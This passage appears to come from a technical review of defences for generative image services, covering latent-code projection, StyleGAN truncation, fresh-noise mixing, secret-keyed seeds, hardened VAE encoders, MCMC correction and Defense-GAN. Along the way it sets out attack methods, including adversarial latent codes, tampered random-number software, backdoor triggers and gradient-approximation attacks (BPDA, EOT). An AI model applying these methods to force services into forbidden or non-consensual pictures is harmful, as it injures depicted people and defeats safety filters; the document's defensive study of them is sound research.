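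A projection therefore protects a generator only if no code in the allowed set produces the attacker's picture, which depends on the generator. In the small GANs that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, many allowed codes did. By contrast, *ReNO* (2024) describes a method for improving text-to-image pictures by optimising the starting noise. When the method was used to maximise one colour channel and suppress the other two, with a penalty that kept the norm of the noise typical, it never produced a completely red or blue picture.

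However, a norm penalty constrains the noise less strictly than a projection does. *ORIGEN* (2025), which optimises noise to control which way objects face, notes that such a penalty does not directly prevent the noise from moving far from the original distribution. The result for red and blue pictures also covers only one extreme target, whereas many forbidden pictures look statistically ordinary.

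### StyleGAN's larger latent spaces

StyleGAN, a family of GANs best known for realistic faces, has three kinds of latent code, and it matters a great deal which one a service accepts. The generator starts from a code $z$ with 512 coordinates and rescales it to a sphere, so the two codes in the rescaling example would give the same StyleGAN picture. A mapping network then converts $z$ into another vector of 512 numbers, $w$, and each of the 18 layers that draw the picture receives a copy of $w$. Researchers call the space of these vectors W. If each layer receives a different vector, the code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, and researchers call this larger space W+.

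In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) tried to reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings with a StyleGAN trained only on human faces. Searching in W did not give reasonable results, but searching in W+ reproduced all five kinds, although the faces came out best.

Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers cover it. When they blended the codes of two unrelated pictures, the outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images.

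They also measured the distance of each code from the average face's code. The mean distance was 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 75 for dogs, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. A limit of 60 would have separated the faces from the rest in this small collection. It would also have accepted awkward but legitimate photographs, such as one of a face shifted 140 pixels to the right, whose code was at a distance of 49. But nothing in the search kept the codes of cats and cars close to the average, and an attacker who knew the limit would have a reason to keep them close.

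Later work on inversion did try to keep codes close, in order to make the pictures easier to edit. Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020), in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, first looked for a space in which distance reflects how common a code is. The coordinates of $w$ are heavily skewed, so they undid the mapping network's last nonlinear step to obtain a vector $x$, then removed the correlations and equalised the variances:

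$$v = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, U^{T}(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of $x$, the columns of $U$ are its main directions of variation, and $\Lambda$ contains the variances along them. The result is close to a standard normal distribution. Faces generated from normal draws of $v$ had an FID of 3.28, compared with 2.81 for ordinary StyleGAN2 samples and 76.63 for draws from a normal distribution fitted directly to W. A service that must accept codes in W could therefore run its latent check on $v$.

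For inversion, Zhu and colleagues worked in W+ and added a penalty of $\lambda\|v\|^2$, computed over all 18 vectors. The table compares how well inversion under different constraints reproduced 120 photographs that were not in StyleGAN2's training data. A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio and a lower FID are better.

| Where the search may put the code | Signal-to-noise ratio | FID |
|---|---|---|
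| Anywhere in W+ | 23.45 dB | 36.60 |
| W+, weak penalty (λ = 0.001) | 23.00 dB | 43.99 |
| W+, recommended penalty (λ = 0.005) | 21.45 dB | 49.91 |
| W+, strong penalty (λ = 0.01) | 20.64 dB | 53.89 |
| On the sphere, as in PULSE | 21.63 dB | 64.63 |
| A single vector in W | 19.47 dB | 46.49 |

The typical pixel error rose from about 7% of the brightness range with full freedom in W+ to about 12% with a single vector. Some details vanished, such as a nose ring that the generator had never learned to draw. The constraint still helped with editing. When reviewers compared results with the recommended penalty and with no penalty, they chose the penalised version for 39% of reconstructions but 80% of edits that changed a person's age.

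These photographs showed faces, so the figures also apply to an attacker who wants an image of a recognisable person in a situation that person never agreed to. The constraint would hinder this attacker no more than it hinders an honest editor. It is more likely to stop someone who wants a face generator to draw something other than a face. Menon and colleagues allowed the 18 vectors to differ slightly and found that loosening the constraints further generally led to unrealistic faces or to pictures that weren't faces. A service that doesn't need W+ codes can reject them.

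### Truncation towards the average code

Many StyleGAN users already move codes towards the average to avoid malformed pictures. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the formula

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average code and $\psi$ is below 1. At $\psi = 0$, every code gives the same average face. The method is called truncation, but as *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) points out, it compresses all codes towards the mean and cuts none of them off.

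Truncation alone is no defence, because an attacker can compensate for it in advance. If the service halves a code's distance from the average, the attacker submits a code twice as far away, and the generator receives the code the attacker wanted. The service also has to limit how far a submitted code can be from the average. With a limit of 60 and $\psi = 0.5$, every code ends up within 30 of the average, slightly closer than the typical face that Abdal and colleagues embedded.

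Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compared several ways of restricting StyleGAN codes for their effect on picture quality and variety, not security. Moving each unusual code to the nearest point of a denser region gave the best balance of the two. It did considerably better than rejecting such codes because it preserved more of the variety at the edges of the distribution. It also leaves ordinary codes unchanged, whereas truncation changes all codes.

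Truncation favours whichever racial group is in the majority in the training data. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to judge the race of faces from a StyleGAN2 model whose training photographs were 69% white and 4% Black. Without truncation, 4% of the generated faces appeared Black, but none did at $\psi = 0.5$. When the training set was mostly Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces.

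A smaller latent space does not necessarily contain fewer harmful pictures. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) searched StyleGAN2 codes for pictures that people recognise but an image classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, 4.7% of starting codes led to such a picture without truncation and 13.5% did at $\psi = 0.5$, though the pictures became less varied. The increase was smaller for handwritten digits, and there was none for clothing at the same setting. The search still worked inside the truncated space, although its aim was to fool a classifier rather than to produce forbidden content.

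### Mixing in fresh noise

A fixed projection fails because the attacker can calculate its result. A service can make the result unpredictable by mixing the submitted code with noise $\epsilon$ that it draws from the prior after the code arrives.

A plain average, $(z + \epsilon)/2$, would be wrong. Its coordinates have a variance of only ½, so Stable Diffusion's noise would have a norm of about 90 instead of 128. To find the right weights, suppose that the service multiplies the code by $a$ and the fresh noise by $s$. Both have variance 1 in every coordinate and are independent, so the mixture has variance $a^2 + s^2$. For this to equal 1, $a$ must be $\sqrt{1-s^2}$:

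$$z' = \sqrt{1-s^2}\;z + s\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so if $z$ follows the prior, $z'$ does too. Diffusion training uses the same rule to add noise to an image, where $s^2$ is the share of noise added at one step.

At $s = 0.5$, the original code has a weight of $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$, which is also its correlation with the new code, and accounts for 75% of the new code's variance. With 16,384 coordinates, the new code lies about 66 units from the old one, on a sphere of radius 128. The original accounts for 99% of the variance at $s = 0.1$, 19% at $s = 0.9$, and none at $s = 1$.

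The service should rescale the code before mixing in fresh noise. Otherwise an attacker could submit a code a hundred times too long, and the noise would have hardly any effect. Mixing alone also does little to correct the length. The code with a norm of 30 would still have a norm of about 28 after mixing at $s = 0.5$.

Even in the right order, mixing doesn't rule out an adaptive attack. The attacker can't cancel noise that hasn't been drawn yet, but can simulate many draws of $\epsilon$ and look for a code that works for most of them. How often such codes exist for an unmodified generator appears to be an open question. An evaluation would have to measure, for several values of $s$, both the success rate of an attacker who optimises over the random draws and the damage to honest users' edits.

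The nearest published test concerns tampered models. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) add small amounts of noise to a submitted code, generate a picture from each version and measure how similar the pictures are. They argue that small changes to a clean code give different pictures, while a code with a planted trigger keeps producing the attacker's target, so high similarity reveals the trigger. On models without prompts, the method's average AUC was close to 100%, meaning that triggered codes almost always scored higher than clean ones. *UFID* works without access to the model's weights, and its precision was at most 8 percentage points below that of TERD, which needs them.

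This is a reason to use fresh noise to detect triggers but not to rely on it to remove them. Guan and colleagues suggest a weight of around 0.01, so their results don't show what happens at $s = 0.5$. The formula suggests much of a trigger would survive, since a shift of length 3.7 would shrink only to 3.2.

If small changes do alter honest users' pictures substantially, mixing also makes the service less useful to them. The same code would give a different picture every time, and the codes that editors recover from photographs would no longer reproduce those photographs. The service could reduce the first problem by computing $\epsilon$ from the submitted code and a secret key, so that a repeated request gives the same result, but an attacker who found a working code could then reuse it.

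### Letting the service draw all the noise

At $s = 1$ nothing remains of the submitted code, so the service might as well stop accepting codes and draw all the noise itself.

Users who optimise noise for legitimate reasons lose the most. *InitNO* (2024) adjusts the starting noise so that a picture matches its prompt better. *InpaintSLat* (2026) adjusts it to fill in missing parts of three-dimensional objects while leaving the rest intact. Without a penalty on four moments, its search increasingly distorted the newly generated region.

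A service can run the optimisation itself and so offer many of these functions without accepting codes. It can also optimise for safety. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* adjusts the prompt together with the noise used at all 50 denoising steps, about 819,000 values in total. This takes more computation than drawing noise at random, but it can avoid a harmful picture that ordinary noise would have produced.

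### Noise from a source the attacker doesn't control

Drawing the noise on the service's side helps only if the random numbers are truly random. You et al. tested DiffusionHijack, their attack through tampered random-number software, in 100 trials per condition. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures.

| Model | Tampered software | Untampered software | Quantum noise, software still tampered |
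|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.402 |

The tampering completely determined the output when the attacker knew the prompt. Fixed noise gave much less control when the prompt was unknown. At the usual guidance scale, the similarity was 0.222, compared with 0.109 for independent noise.

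The quantum source reduced similarity only to the level of ordinary, untampered software. The experiment therefore shows the value of independent noise but gives no evidence that the noise has to be quantum. You et al. base their case for quantum noise on a proof that a quantum source has zero probability of reproducing the attacker's chosen code, whatever the attacker's computing power. But any continuous source that is independent of the attacker has the same property. In practice, a cryptographic generator with a secret 256-bit seed would also be unpredictable to any realistic attacker.

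You and colleagues name cheaper sources of randomness than a quantum card: the operating system's entropy pool, the random-number instructions built into many processors, and services that combine several hardware sources. They accept that the first two would stop the attacks they tested. They object that an attacker might recover the internal state of an entropy pool and that users have to trust the processor's manufacturer, but buyers of a quantum card have to trust its manufacturer too. For most services, the operating system's source seems sufficient, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

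The choice of random number source also does not protect against an attacker who can replace other parts of the program, such as the code that loads the numbers or converts them to a normal distribution.

The experiments took their quantum numbers from a file generated in advance, which is another weak point. The file held 50 million values, enough for about 3,000 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. An attacker could learn the noise beforehand by reading the file, or choose it by writing to the file.

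The published procedure also supplies only the starting noise. Samplers that add fresh noise during denoising would still call the random-number function at every step, and You and colleagues found that tampering can control those calls too. A service that uses such a sampler should take all its noise from the trusted source.

A separate, verified process could draw the noise and run the model, so that packages installed for other purposes never share its memory. The operator can also run the same prompt twice without setting a seed. Identical pictures would reveal the simplest form of the attack, but not a version that only a particular prompt triggers.

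### Choosing and retrying seeds

Many services let users choose a seed so they can return to a picture and refine the prompt. The service's own generator still produces the noise, but the user can pick among the results. *CARINOX* (2025) uses this kind of selection for a benign purpose. It optimises five starting noises for the same prompt and keeps the picture that scores best.

An attacker who submits a code can match a desired noise pattern exactly, but one who can only choose a seed has far less control. The best of 1,000 seeds will typically produce noise about 3 standard deviations out in the direction of that pattern, and the best of a million about 4.8. The best of all 4.3 billion or so 32-bit seeds reaches roughly 6.2. Since the noise has a norm of 128, even that seed's noise has a correlation of less than 0.05 with the pattern.

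This rules out most finely constructed codes, but an attacker can still search for a seed that activates a short trigger. Searching seeds also works when ordinary noise often leads to unwanted pictures, as it did in tests by Weng and colleagues even after concept erasure.

The greatest danger is a search that the service can't detect. If the service runs a public model with a standard random-number generator, an attacker can try millions of seeds on a private copy and submit only the one that works. The service can prevent this by combining each seed with a secret key before generating the noise. Honest users still get the same picture when they repeat a seed, but attackers have to test every seed through the service, where output checks and request limits apply. Using a separate key for each account also stops attackers from sharing seeds that work, but it means honest users can't share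 theirs either.

Users can still get an unwanted picture by retrying. If one request in 1,000 produces an unwanted picture that the output check misses, a user who makes 100 requests in a day has about a 10% chance of getting at least one. Fresh noise and a hidden seed don't lower this chance, so the service has to allow fewer attempts, improve the output check or change the model.

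## Making the encoder harder to mislead

A small change to an uploaded picture may move its latent code so far that the decoder reconstructs something else, so drawing fresh noise and hiding seeds don't fully protect a service that edits uploaded pictures.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle demonstrated this attack on VAEs in 2016. Kos, Fischer and Song extended it in 2017 to target the decoder's output and classifiers that take the latent code as input.

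### Moving a picture's code

Suppose the attacker has a harmless picture $x$ and wants the decoder to produce a target $x_t$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that brings the two codes together:

$$\min_{\delta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x+\delta)\,\big\|\,q(z \mid x_t)\big) + C\,\|\delta\|$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the normal distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to $x$. A larger $C$ keeps the change smaller but limits how close the code can get to the target's.

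An attack can partly succeed, because the output can resemble the target more or less closely. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) therefore repeated each attack with 51 values of $C$ and plotted the distance between output and target against the size of the change to the input picture. They scaled both axes from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the curve. An area near 1 means the output stays far from the target even when the attacker changes the picture a lot.

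The attacks used 20 pairs of pictures from each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and faces (CelebA). One of the models was DRAW, a VAE that builds its picture over several steps and can focus on one region at a time. The table gives the average area, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
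| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

DRAW looks almost immune when the attacker targets the latent code, but its score halves when the attacker targets the finished picture. Without the attention mechanism, its advantage disappears. Testing only one of these attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

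None of the attacks reproduced the target well without visibly changing the input. This limits an attacker when a filter or a person inspects the picture before it reaches the encoder, or when the victim uploads a picture that the attacker prepared. If nobody checks uploads, an attacker can simply upload the target.

### Why small changes have large effects

*Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to how VAEs learn. The training objective constrains the encoder's output only for the training pictures. In a toy model with a finite number of possible pictures, the encoder's output for any picture missing from the training set stayed at its random initial value, but the decoder became smooth, meaning that nearby codes gave similar pictures.

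Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, put more weight on the noise that the encoder adds to its codes. With almost no noise, the VAE can behave like a lookup table in which neighbouring codes represent unrelated pictures. More noise makes the codes of different pictures overlap, so the decoder can reconstruct well only if overlapping codes represent similar pictures. Noise may not be essential, though, since Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues report that their deterministic autoencoder is also robust.

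### Independent coordinates and several layers

To increase the overlap, Willetts and colleagues penalise dependence between the coordinates of the code. They subtract this term from the usual training objective:

$$(\beta - 1)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole training set and $q(z_j)$ is that of a single coordinate. The divergence, called the *total correlation*, is zero when the coordinates are independent. A simpler method, the β-VAE, multiplies the VAE's entire penalty on codes by β, but this blurs the reconstructions more.

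Their second measure is a hierarchy of several layers of latent codes, with the penalty on the top layer. The decoder has to receive all the layers. When it received only the lowest one, the penalty brought no comparable gain in robustness, presumably because an attacker needed to manipulate only that layer.

In one test, the attack was meant to make a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman come out as the editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour. With the penalty alone, the output did not clearly resemble either of them, and with the hierarchy added, it still looked like Jackman.

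At the strongest penalties, the value the attacker was trying to minimise was about ten million times higher for the hierarchical model. This figure exaggerates the protection, because a divergence between narrow distributions can be enormous even when their means differ only moderately. The negative log-likelihood of the target given the attacked code, which is a more direct measure of the effect on the picture, only doubled.

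The accuracy of classifiers that read the codes is easier to interpret:

| Dataset | Ordinary VAE | Total-correlation penalty | Penalty and hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no attack | 72% | 69% | 78% |
| SVHN, attacked | 15% | 46% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 16% | 26% | 39% |

Willetts and colleagues adapted the attack to the hierarchy by targeting all layers at once, which worked better than targeting the top or bottom layer alone. The attack lowered even the best model's score on house numbers by 21 percentage points.

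### Training on the worst nearby picture

Cemgil and colleagues instead train what they call a smooth encoder on the region around each picture. At every training step, they search for the small change to the picture that moves its code's distribution furthest, then penalise the distance between the codes of the original and changed pictures. This resembles adversarial training of a classifier but needs no labels.

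One test compared an ordinary VAE with a smooth encoder on 17 yes-or-no questions about CelebA faces. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the ordinary VAE, accuracy under attack was 0% on all 17 questions. With the smooth encoder, it was 86.5% for baldness and 84.4% for moustaches, but 1.1% for smiling and 0.6% for lipstick.

The dataset's composition probably explains much of this spread. Few CelebA faces are bald or have moustaches, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "no" for these attributes is accurate and hard to mislead. About half of the faces smile, and about half wear lipstick. The defence gave almost no benefit on these balanced attributes.

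In a second paper, *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues avoid the computationally intensive search. They decode a code into a picture, encode that picture again and penalise any difference between the new code and the old one. In an ordinary VAE the two codes differ, and when the researchers repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture drifted away from the original.

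The table shows how accurately a classifier recognised coloured digits from their codes, with training times relative to an ordinary VAE.

| Training method | No attack | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained for 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained for 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 |
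| Re-encoding | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 |
| Re-encoding, added after training | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 |

A smooth encoder protects against changes up to the size it was trained for and may fail on slightly larger ones. Re-encoding has no such built-in limit, and its protection weakens more gradually as the changes grow. The version in the last row starts from a trained VAE, leaves the decoder unchanged and needs no image dataset, because the decoder generates the training images. It protects less, but someone who has downloaded a model without its dataset could use it.

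These defences are part of the encoder's weights, so an attacker who computes gradients through the encoder automatically accounts for them. The strength of the search still matters. Cemgil and colleagues attacked the smooth encoder with 100 steps and 10 restarts, and note that accuracy was typically much higher against weaker attacks, such as 50 steps without restarts.

### Correcting the code after encoding

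Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, leave the trained model unchanged and correct each code before decoding it. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution by taking many small random steps. The distribution here is the *posterior*, which gives high probability to codes that are plausible under the prior and that decode to something like the submitted picture:

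$$p(z \mid x_a) \ \propto\ p(x_a \mid z)\; p(z)$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked picture. The encoder provides only the starting point for the random steps. If the attack has moved the code to one that decodes to a different picture, $p(x_a \mid z)$ is low there, and the steps tend to lead back towards codes that match $x_a$. Since $x_a$ still looks mostly like the original picture, the reconstruction should too.

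A theorem bounds how far the corrected codes can be from those that the encoder would have given the clean picture $x$. The distance is the total variation (TV), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV} \ \le\ \mathrm{TV}\big(q^{(t)}(z \mid x_a),\, p(z \mid x_a)\big) + \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)} + o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big)$$

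The first term measures how far the chain is from the posterior after $t$ steps, and it shrinks as the chain runs longer. The second is the encoder's ordinary error on the clean picture, which the correction does not remove. The third depends on the attack and goes to zero as the size of the change does, but the theorem gives no value for it at any particular size. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect the correction to help, but it does not guarantee protection against an attack with changes of 0.1. The bound is also uninformative if the divergence in the second term is 2, because that term alone then equals 1, the largest possible distance.

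In practice, the correction often worked well. Kuzina and colleagues compared the reconstructions of clean and attacked pictures using a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical pictures. The table gives the results for changes of up to 0.1.

| Defence | Digits | Clothing | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Total-correlation penalty | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
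| MCMC correction | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

For the β-VAE on coloured digits, the paper's main comparison gives 0.75 instead of 0.50. This looks like a copying error, since 0.75 is the result for plain digits.

The middle rows support the paper's finding that earlier defences carry over poorly from one dataset to another. The β-VAE helped with both kinds of digits but made matters worse for clothing, even though Kuzina and colleagues had chosen the most robust of three penalty strengths. The total-correlation penalty helped with none of the three datasets at this size of change. This doesn't refute Willetts and colleagues, who used other datasets and got their best results with hierarchical models, whereas the models here had a single layer. Still, an owner can't assume a defence will work on pictures unlike those in the original tests.

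In the main experiments, the attacker knew the encoder but not the correction. Kuzina and colleagues consider this reasonable because the correction needs the decoder, which an attacker may not have, although anyone can download the decoder of a public model.

They also ran an adaptive test in which the attacker optimised through the correction. The attack largely failed, and the reconstructions of the clean and attacked pictures were about as similar as the pictures themselves. The output changed much only when the attacker could make very large changes, and at that size the attack visibly redrew the digit, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9.

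This is encouraging, but it may mean either that small harmful changes don't exist once the code has been corrected or that the search failed to find them. The correction takes a different random path each time, so the attacker's gradients are noisy, and a search that averaged over many paths might do better. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the more sophisticated adaptive attacks developed against classifiers.

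### A guaranteed margin

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, offer a guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. They limit each network's *Lipschitz constant* to $M$, which means that its outputs never differ by more than $M$ times the difference between its inputs. To enforce this in a network with $L$ layers, they make each layer's weight matrix orthonormal so that it can't magnify differences, use an activation function that can't magnify them either, and multiply each layer's result by $M^{1/L}$.

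Because the encoder draws its codes at random, the guarantee is a matter of probability. With probability above $p$, the reconstructions before and after the attack differ by at most $r$, provided that the change to the picture is shorter than

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-p)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

where $a$ is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, $b$ is that of the encoder's mean, and $\sigma$ is the encoder's standard deviation, which the owner fixes in advance. A second formula sometimes gives a larger margin. The owner can calculate both before training.

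The experiments used $r = 8$ and $p = 0.5$. With both constants at 5 and $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, the formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\sqrt{0.5 \times 1.6^2 - 0.04} \approx 0.22$$

An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so a change of length 0.22, spread evenly, alters each pixel by 0.8% of the brightness range. An output difference of 8 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 29%. So the guarantee allows the output to change 36 times as much as the input, and it holds only a little more than half the time. With both constants at 10, the certified change shrinks to 0.05.

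Barrett and colleagues found that the real margins were larger than the certified ones, and that these VAEs resisted attacks better on average than ordinary VAEs. They acknowledge that the bounds are often loose and suggest that this may be unavoidable for a guarantee given before training. They tested only small networks, with three fully connected layers and usually 10 latent coordinates, on images of digits and clothing.

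The constraint also spreads the codes far beyond the prior. A latent check would reject many of them, and codes drawn from the prior would decode badly. Giving more weight to the VAE's usual penalty on codes reduced this spread.

### What robustness costs

Most of these defences make reconstructions worse, and stronger protection usually worsens them further. In experiments by Kuzina and colleagues, an ordinary VAE had a squared reconstruction error of 579 on plain digits. A β-VAE raised the error to 824 at β = 2 and to 2,499 at β = 10. The total-correlation penalty raised it by about as much at β = 2, but only to 1,686 at β = 10. Willetts and colleagues found that their hierarchical models lost quality more slowly as the penalty increased and often reconstructed pictures at least as well as an ordinary VAE.

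Barrett and colleagues put the useful range of Lipschitz constants for certified VAEs between about 5 and 10, which leaves the owner little choice. With lower constants, reconstructions suffered too much, and with higher ones, the models were no more robust than ordinary VAEs.

It is unclear how much smooth encoders and re-encoding degrade a model's output. On coloured digits, Cemgil and colleagues report almost no increase in squared error, from 1,369 to between 1,372 and 1,379. The FID rose from 12.4 to 15.5 with re-encoding, while one smooth encoder improved it to 11.7. But Kuzina and colleagues trained their own VAE on coloured digits and got an error of 261 and an FID of 2.1. They suspect a mistake in the earlier papers and were working with those researchers to resolve it. If the baseline was faulty, the small differences from it are weak evidence of how much these defences would degrade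 a good model.

On clean pictures, MCMC correction reduced reconstruction error by 17% for digits, 6% for clothing and 21% for coloured digits. But it also lowered classification accuracy on clean pictures, from 90% to 76% for digits, from 78% to 56% for clothing, and from 100% to 42% for the shapes of coloured digits. One likely reason is that the classifiers were trained on the encoder's mean codes but tested on random samples. A service that only reproduces uploads may benefit from the correction, but one that also classifies the code would have to retrain its classifier or give it the uncorrected code.

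The correction is also slow. For a small VAE, 100 steps raised the time per picture from 0.1 to about 10 milliseconds, which few users would notice. For NVAE, a larger hierarchical model that generates faces, the time rose from 0.4 to 6.5 seconds with 100 steps and to 63 seconds with 1,000, the number used in the face experiments. Tests on digits suggest that a service could use fewer steps, because most of the benefit came within the first 100.

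### From small autoencoders to latent diffusion

None of these experiments used the encoder of a latent diffusion model. Most of the VAEs had between 4 and 128 latent coordinates, whereas Stable Diffusion's encoder produces 16,384. The experiments also passed the picture straight from encoder to decoder, but an editing service adds noise to the code and denoises it under a new prompt before decoding. That process might remove a small displacement of the code or amplify it.

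Willetts and colleagues' explanation suggests that the encoders in latent diffusion models are vulnerable, because these models penalise the distribution of their compressed codes only slightly, which leaves the encoder free to add very little noise. Perturbations that protect artists' work rely on the same weakness, so hardening the encoder would also make some of them less effective.

Retraining the encoder creates a problem that a stand-alone VAE doesn't have. The denoising network was trained on the original encoder's codes, so edits will get worse if the new encoder gives ordinary pictures different codes. The owner would have to retrain the denoising network too, or require the new encoder to match the old one on clean pictures. Adding re-encoding after training seems the easiest of these methods to adapt, since it already keeps the decoder fixed.

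MCMC correction would avoid retraining, but it needs a prior for the compressed codes, and the standard normal distribution describes those poorly. The owner could drop the prior and search only for a code that decodes to the uploaded picture. This would still counter an attack that exploits the encoder alone, but every step would require running a large decoder and computing its gradients. It would not help against a picture whose correct code causes errors in the denoising network.

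## Projecting an input image through a generative model

A service can also clean each uploaded picture before encoding it, without changing its encoder. It tries to remove the attacker's change by replacing the picture with a similar one that a generative model could have produced. Researchers developed this method mainly to protect classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows, and have tested it almost entirely on them. Most papers report *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them.

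### Searching a GAN for the nearest picture

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean pictures of the kind the classifier would receive. Given a picture $x$, their defence looks for the latent code whose output comes closest:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The images that $G$ can produce form its *range*, so the defence projects $x$ onto that range. The defender does this by running ordinary GAN inversion on every input image.

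Gradient descent from a single random code often stops at a poor match for the input image. Samangouei and colleagues therefore ran 200 steps from each of 10 random codes and kept the best result. The number of restarts made a large difference. More steps helped with clean pictures, but beyond a certain point they lowered accuracy on attacked ones because the search began to reproduce the attacker's change.

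The distance that remains after the search can also serve as an alarm. The service refuses the picture if

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$, since clean pictures should lie closer to the range than altered ones. The alarm worked well against large changes when the search had enough steps and restarts. Small changes were hard to detect without also refusing many honest pictures.

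Defense-GAN's first results looked excellent. One classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) labelled 99.7% of clean pictures correctly. A one-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range cut its accuracy to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.8%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a much stronger iterative method, accuracy was 14.1% without the defence and 98.9% with it.

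On pictures of clothing, however, Defense-GAN worked better against the attacker who knew more. The same classifier design kept 87.9% accuracy when the one-step attacker had full access to the classifier and the defence, but only 48% to 59% when the attacker had access to neither and prepared the pictures on a substitute network. Extra knowledge can't make a competent attacker weaker, so the attack with full access must have been failing for some technical reason.

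### Attacks that follow a useless gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained this kind of failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Many adversarial pictures may exist, but an attacker who searches by gradient descent won't find them if the defence makes the gradient wrong, random or vanishingly small. To differentiate through Defense-GAN, an attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through all 200 steps of the defender's search, and such a long chain tends to give a useless gradient. In the original tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit on how much it could change the picture. A working attack should always succeed under those conditions, but this one fooled even the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time.

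Athalye and colleagues used two techniques to get around such defences. *Backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA, suits a cleaning step $g$ that returns something similar to its input. The attacker runs $g$ normally to see what the classifier $f$ receives, but pretends when computing the gradient that $g$ changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Each step then goes in a slightly wrong direction, but over many steps the search usually still makes progress.

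*Expectation over transformation*, or EOT, deals with defences that draw random numbers. An attacker who computes the gradient for one draw fits the picture to random numbers that will never come up again. EOT averages over $N$ draws of the random transformation $t$ instead:

$$\nabla_x\, E_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques and a related change of variables to re-examine nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and six of those failed completely. One of the six was PixelDefend, which resembles Defense-GAN but uses another kind of generative model. Its accuracy on small photographs fell from the originally reported 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN held up best of the seven, with 55% accuracy on digits under BPDA.

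### Adversarial images inside the range

Defense-GAN assumes that an adversarial picture lies outside the generator's range, so that projection removes what makes it adversarial. Athalye and colleagues tested this by searching the latent codes directly for an image close to a real digit that the classifier would get wrong:

$$\min_z\ \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong, and $c$ sets the weight of $\ell$. The search succeeded for every digit, in under a minute each. The changes were on average 1.46 times as large as those needed against the undefended classifier. A typical pixel changed by about 8% of the brightness range instead of 5%.

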